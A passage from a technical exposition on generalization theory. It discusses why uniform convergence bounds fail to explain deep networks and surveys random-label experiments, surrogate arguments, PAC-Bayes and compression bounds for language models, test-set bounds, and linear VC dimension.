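A better proof would not make these bounds small, because the uniform deviation itself can be large. If d ≥ kn, we can give each example its own group of k points from a shattered set and draw the example uniformly from that group. Some function in the class equals 1 at every sampled point and 0 at the others, so the uniform deviation is 1 − 1/k. For a yes-or-no classifier with 1.65 million weights trained on 50,000 examples, we could take k = 32 even if the dimension only equalled the number of weights, so the deviation could be 0.97.

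A network with more weights than examples can still have d below n, because some architectures have redundant weights. But *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) shows that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + p weights can produce any labels on any n distinct inputs with p coordinates, so d is at least n for that network.

To see why, we choose a direction a in which the n inputs have different projections, and number the inputs in increasing order of projection. The j-th hidden unit outputs max(0, a·x − b_j), with b_j between the projections of inputs j − 1 and j, so it returns 0 on all inputs before the j-th. The network's output on the k-th input therefore depends only on the first k output weights, and we can set these weights one at a time to match any list of labels.

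### Networks that fit random labels

Standard training methods also find such fits in practice. Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks with the same settings. The table shows their results without regularisation (techniques meant to prevent overfitting, such as penalising large weights).

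| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% |

After training on random labels, test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

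When the labels are random, the Inception network on CIFAR10 has an empirical risk of 0 and a true risk of 0.9. A bound on the gap between these risks that depends only on the class, the training method and n must also hold for random labels, so it cannot be below about 0.9. With true labels, the gap between training and test error was only 0.14. To distinguish the two cases, a bound must depend on the labels or on the particular network that training produced.

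Regularisation does not supply the missing explanation. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and random cropping of the images together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on them. On ImageNet, explicit regularisers lowered the larger Inception network's training accuracy on random labels only from 95.20% to about 90%. AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels when trained with weight decay.

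*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiment counts against the idea that training effectively searches only a small class of simple functions. If it did, training error would be close to true risk, so random labels would produce a high training error. But the experiment leaves open whether the networks learned from *true* labels form a smaller class with a useful bound.

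### More data can make a bound worse

After 2017, many researchers looked for that smaller class by replacing the number of weights with measures of their size, such as the distance the weights move during training. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested how two of the resulting bounds change with the number of training examples. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. They used stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of one, which adjusts the weights after each image.

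The test error fell roughly like n^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. The bounds grew because the distance from the initial weights and the product of the layers' norms both increased with n, and this outweighed the factor 1/√n. A bound that rises as the error falls cannot explain why more data helps. The growth is not universal, however, since the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

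### When even the learned predictors have no useful bound

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether any choice of class could work. They considered the smallest possible class, which contains only the functions the algorithm learns from a set of typical samples with total probability at least 1 − δ. In their main example, the uniform deviation over this class is still close to 1, even though every function in it has a very small risk.

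Each input has two parts, and the label y is +1 or −1. The first part is x_1 = 2yu, where u is a fixed vector with squared length 1/n, and it determines the label. The second part x_2 is Gaussian noise with D coordinates and an expected squared length of 32. One gradient step from zero gives a linear classifier with weights

w_1 = 2nu and w_2 = Σ y_i x_{2,i}.

On a new input, the first part adds w_1·x_1 = 4y to the score, and the noise adds a random number with standard deviation about 32√(n/D), which is 1 if D = 1,024n. For this D, the classifier therefore errs on about 3 in 100,000 new inputs.

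Because w_2 contains each training input's noise, that noise adds about 32y to the input's score. If we reverse the noise in every training example, replacing x_2 with −x_2 and keeping the labels, the score becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample has the same distribution as the original. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, a sample and its reversal are both in the set of typical samples. The class then contains the function learned from the reversal, which has a tiny average risk but is wrong on every example in the original sample. Restricting the norms or other properties of the weights cannot remove these functions, because the algorithm learns them from typical data. The argument also works when the examples have different distributions, provided that the noise in each example is symmetric.

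A similar effect appears in a trained ReLU network. Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on n points, with n between about 4,000 and 65,000. The test error fell like 1/√n. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points, even though these have the same distribution as the training data.

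The result concerns two-sided deviations. A one-sided uniform bound does hold, because all the functions in the smallest class have low risk, so their average risk never exceeds their empirical risk by much. But proving the bound this way requires already knowing that the risks are low. The result also does not cover training with explicit regularisation.

It is also compatible with classical learning theory, in which a class is learnable under every distribution only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that this theorem does not establish whether uniform convergence can explain one algorithm's success on one distribution.

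### Applying the bound to a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They compare the learned function f̂ with a surrogate g, which may be random and need not be computable in practice:

P̄f̂ − R̂(f̂) = [P̄f̂ − P̄g] + [P̄g − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R̂(f̂)].

Uniform convergence over the possible surrogates bounds the middle bracket. The other two need separate arguments.

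In the linear example, we can take the surrogate that sets w_2 to zero. It makes no errors, so the second and third brackets are zero, and the Gaussian calculation bounds the first. The complicated part of the classifier affects predictions only near the reversed training points, and new inputs almost never fall there.

Negrea and colleagues give an example with yes-or-no labels and inputs of, say, 40 bits. The learned classifier is wrong only on the inputs obtained by flipping every bit of a training input. With 10,000 training examples its risk is below 10⁻⁸, but the expected uniform deviation over the possible classifiers is above 0.9999. The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training input and redraws them at random for each prediction, which spreads each error over 2^k inputs. With k = 20, their Rademacher argument bounds the generalisation gap by about 0.07.

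A direct argument gives a better bound here. For any training set, the surrogate errs at any given input with probability at most n/2^k, which is about 0.01, so its empirical and average risks differ by at most that much. The original classifier's risk was also easy to calculate. The example therefore shows that the method can work, but doesn't show that it was needed.

A more substantial case is linear regression with more coefficients than examples, where the algorithm picks the smallest coefficients that fit the data exactly, including the noise in the outcomes. Negrea and colleagues prove that no class containing the learned predictor with probability above 2/3 has an expected deviation that stays below 1.5 times the noise variance. Their surrogate for this predictor is fitted to the same inputs with the noise removed from the outcomes. Under conditions on the inputs' covariance, uniform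 convergence holds for the surrogates, and the learned predictor's risk tends to the noise variance, the lowest value possible.

The empirical risks of the surrogate and the learned predictor differ by about the noise variance, however large the sample. Uniform convergence does not explain this difference, and the proof handles the noise separately. The choice of surrogate can also make the argument circular. If the surrogate is the algorithm's average output over all possible samples, the middle bracket has expected value 0, but the remaining terms restate the original gap.

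### Unequal weights on predictors

The union bound for a finite class gives each function the same share of the failure probability δ, but the shares can differ. Before seeing the data, choose non-negative weights G_0(f) on a countable class that sum to at most 1. Apply the one-sided Hoeffding inequality to each f with failure probability δG_0(f). The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every f satisfies

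P̄f ≤ R̂(f) + √((ln(1/G_0(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The statement is still uniform, but functions with larger weights get tighter guarantees. It holds for any weights fixed in advance, provided the examples are independent, even if their distributions differ.

A compression bound takes the weights G_0(f) from a code that describes each function f by a string of ℓ(f) bits, with no string the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the weights G_0(f) = 2^(−ℓ(f)) sum to at most 1, and ln(1/G_0(f)) becomes ℓ(f) ln 2. If a network compresses well, the guaranteed limit on its gap is therefore small, even if the network has many parameters.

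With 50,000 examples, and leaving out the confidence term, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires compressing the network to about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. Even guaranteeing only that the gap is below 1 requires compressing it to about 144,000 bits, which is 0.09 bits per weight for the small Inception network.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which appeared earlier for dependent data, extend the idea to a predictor drawn at random from a distribution G. For any function φ, an inequality of Donsker and Varadhan gives

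E_G[φ(f)] ≤ KL(G‖G_0) + ln E_{G_0}[exp φ(f)].

Take φ(f) = λ(P̄f − R̂(f)) for a fixed λ > 0. Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expected value of exp φ(f) by exp(λ²/8n) for each f, whatever the P_i are. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every G satisfies

E_G[P̄f] ≤ E_G[R̂(f)] + (KL(G‖G_0) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n).

The bound holds for all G at once, so we can choose G after seeing the data. The bound is small when many networks near the learned one also fit the data, because G can then spread over them and stay closer to G_0.

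People usually deploy one fixed network instead of drawing a new one for each prediction. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, calculate exactly how switching to the network with the average weights changes the generalisation gap. For each example, they subtract the average loss under G from that network's loss. The change is the expected value of this difference minus its sample mean. They bound it using a Rademacher complexity, which is again uniform convergence, but over a different class of functions. In Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, PAC-Bayes bounds for the original classifier are nearly vacuous too.

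### Documents and tokens

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual token. This loss can be arbitrarily large, so the bounds apply to a smoothed model that mixes in a small share of uniform guessing.

If we sample documents independently, each document is one example, and books, code and web pages can have different distributions. Tokens in the same document are not independent. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights, stored at two bits each, and was trained on 10 million documents. For a loss between 0 and 1, the compression term is then about 22, so the bound is useless. Bounds of this kind became informative only for GPT-2 models so heavily compressed that they wrote ungrammatical text.

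*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, its counterpart for sequences in which each term may depend on the earlier ones. The number of tokens then takes the place of n, but the bound applies to the conditional average risk from the previous section, which measures how well the model would predict if we kept every context in the data and redrew only the token after each one.

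New documents contain new contexts, which the bound does not cover. If a phone number always follows the same name, redrawing the next digit gives the same digit, so a model can achieve low conditional risk by memorising the number. Lotfi and colleagues answer that most contexts allow many continuations, which they check by estimating the entropy of the next token. They also estimate the conditional risk for GPT-2 models of different sizes and find a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. But larger models in the same family tend to improve on most measures, so this correlation is weak evidence that the bound controls performance on new text.

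### Numerical bounds for language models

Lotfi and colleagues compute bounds for LLaMA2 models compressed to two bits per weight, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. Their bound on the share of wrong next-token predictions is 47.5% for the model with 7 billion weights and 58.3% for the one with 70 billion, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The compression term is about 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger, so the larger model has the weaker guarantee even though it makes fewer errors on the data.

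Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, obtain bounds that improve with model size. They study Pythia models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power. Their bounds depend on C, the compressed size of the model in natural-log units divided by the number of tokens. The leading term is proportional to C instead of √C because their inequality takes the variance of the losses into account. At a fixed number of bits per weight, C stays nearly constant as models grow, while the training loss, the variance term and the increase in loss from rounding the weights all fall.

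In an illustrative calculation by Finzi and colleagues, the bound is about 1.8 natural-log units above a training loss of 2. A loss of 2 is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to choosing among about 45. They note that the observed gap between training and test loss is extremely small when models see the data only a few times, so most of the 1.8 units come from the method of proof.

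*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts active features in a sparse dictionary instead of weights. Its bounds are below the random-guessing level, though barely so for GPT-2 Small. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, that bound rises to 20.11 bits and becomes vacuous.

The table gives losses in bits per token. The observed loss is a validation loss for the antibody models, which predict sequences of amino acids, and a training loss for the others. Lotfi and colleagues appear to report validation losses in base-10 logarithms, since their loss for random guessing among 29 tokens is 1.46, which is log₁₀ 29. The table converts these losses to bits.

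| Model | Observed loss | Bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody model, 94 million weights (Lotfi and colleagues) | 1.00 | 1.62 | 4.86 |
| Antibody model, 377 million weights (Lotfi and colleagues) | 0.93 | 2.41 | 4.86 |
| Illustrative compute-optimal model (Finzi and colleagues) | 2.9 | 5.5 | 15.6 |
| GPT-2 Small (*Sparse Semantic Dimension*) | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B (*Sparse Semantic Dimension*) | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

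The antibody bounds rank the two models in the opposite order to their validation losses. Someone choosing between them would do better to use the validation set.

Unequal weights are more useful when we are choosing something small, such as a prompt. Suppose we keep a language model fixed and use 100 labelled examples to choose a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. With equal weights on all prompts, the bound on the gap is about 1.05 at 95% confidence, which is vacuous. If we instead weight each prompt by its probability under a language model, and the chosen prompt has an average negative log probability of 2 nats per token, the bound falls to about 0.46. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) takes this approach because there are so many possible prompts that bounds with uninformative weights can be vacuous.

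### Comparing a fixed list of models

The finite-class bound becomes tight when we use it to test models after training. Suppose we fix a list of 20 models and then test them on 10,000 independent new items from several sources. Given the models, their losses on each item are fixed functions, however many weights they have and however we trained them. With 95% confidence, all 20 test error rates are within

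√(ln(800) / 20,000) ≈ 0.018

of the models' average risks. For unrelated models with error rates near one half, a normal approximation gives about 0.015, so the bound is only about 20% too large.

We can compare similar models more precisely by looking at the items on which they disagree. Suppose every pair is expected to disagree on at most 4% of the items. The difference between two losses then has variance at most 0.04, and Bernstein's inequality with a union bound over the 190 pairs gives an error of about 0.01 for every difference in risk. Subtracting the two separate intervals would give an error of 0.037.

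These risks are for the mixture of sources in the test set. The guarantee fails if the test items influenced the models' training, or if developers keep modifying the models after seeing their test scores. For language models, we can average the errors within each document and treat the documents as the independent items, so 10,000 held-out documents give one model's average error to within 0.0136. Although the bound for the smaller LLaMA2 model used 1.2 trillion tokens, it guaranteed only that the gap was at most about 0.06, and it did not cover new contexts.

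A test set measures performance without explaining how training achieved it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that a validation set can make any class effectively small, and consider it still unclear whether uniform convergence explains why practical networks do not overfit. They add that a small generalisation gap does not explain why the training error is low.

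### When another estimator succeeds

Uniform convergence concerns one estimator of risk, the sample mean. If the distribution can be anything, other estimators don't help, because they also require finite VC dimension. Holzman, Moran and Shlimovich (2026) show in *Uniform Laws of Large Numbers in Product Spaces* that other estimators can help when the coordinates of each example are not too strongly dependent.

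Their permutation example uses a grid with N rows and N columns. Each function in the class equals 1 on a set of N cells with exactly one in every row and column, and 0 elsewhere. Under the uniform distribution, every function has expected value 1/N. If we draw 100 cells from a grid with N = 1,000,000, then with probability about 99% no two share a row or a column, so some function in the class equals 1 on all of them. That function has a sample mean of 1, although its expected value is 1/1,000,000.

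The row and column are independent here, so we can combine the row of any draw with the column of any other. The 100 draws then give 10,000 cells, and a permutation can contain at most 100 of them, one for each sampled row. The average over these cells is therefore at most 0.01 for every permutation, and so is the error of this estimate. The sample mean fails on the same 100 draws.

The general theorem uses the linear VC dimension, which is the size of the largest shattered set whose points differ in only one coordinate. It is 1 for permutations. Convex sets in the plane have infinite ordinary VC dimension, but their linear VC dimension is 2 because a line meets a convex set in an interval.

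The theorem also assumes limited dependence between coordinates. For every α > 0 there must be a β > 0, the same for all distributions considered, such that any event with probability at least α has probability at least β when we draw the coordinates independently from their marginal distributions. Uniform estimation is possible for every family of distributions that meets this condition if and only if the linear VC dimension is finite.

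Mixtures of a few sources can qualify. With two coordinates that are independent within each of k sources, Holzman and colleagues show that we can take

β = α² / (k − 1 + α).

For three hospitals and α = 0.1, β is about 0.005. If every example has its own distribution, k can equal n, in which case β shrinks towards 0 as the sample grows. The theorem also assumes i.i.d. draws from the mixture, not one draw from each source.

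For linear VC dimension g, at least order (g + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are necessary, but the general upper bound on the number needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Images have thousands of coordinates, and neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent, so the theorem does not yet give a usable guarantee for image classifiers.
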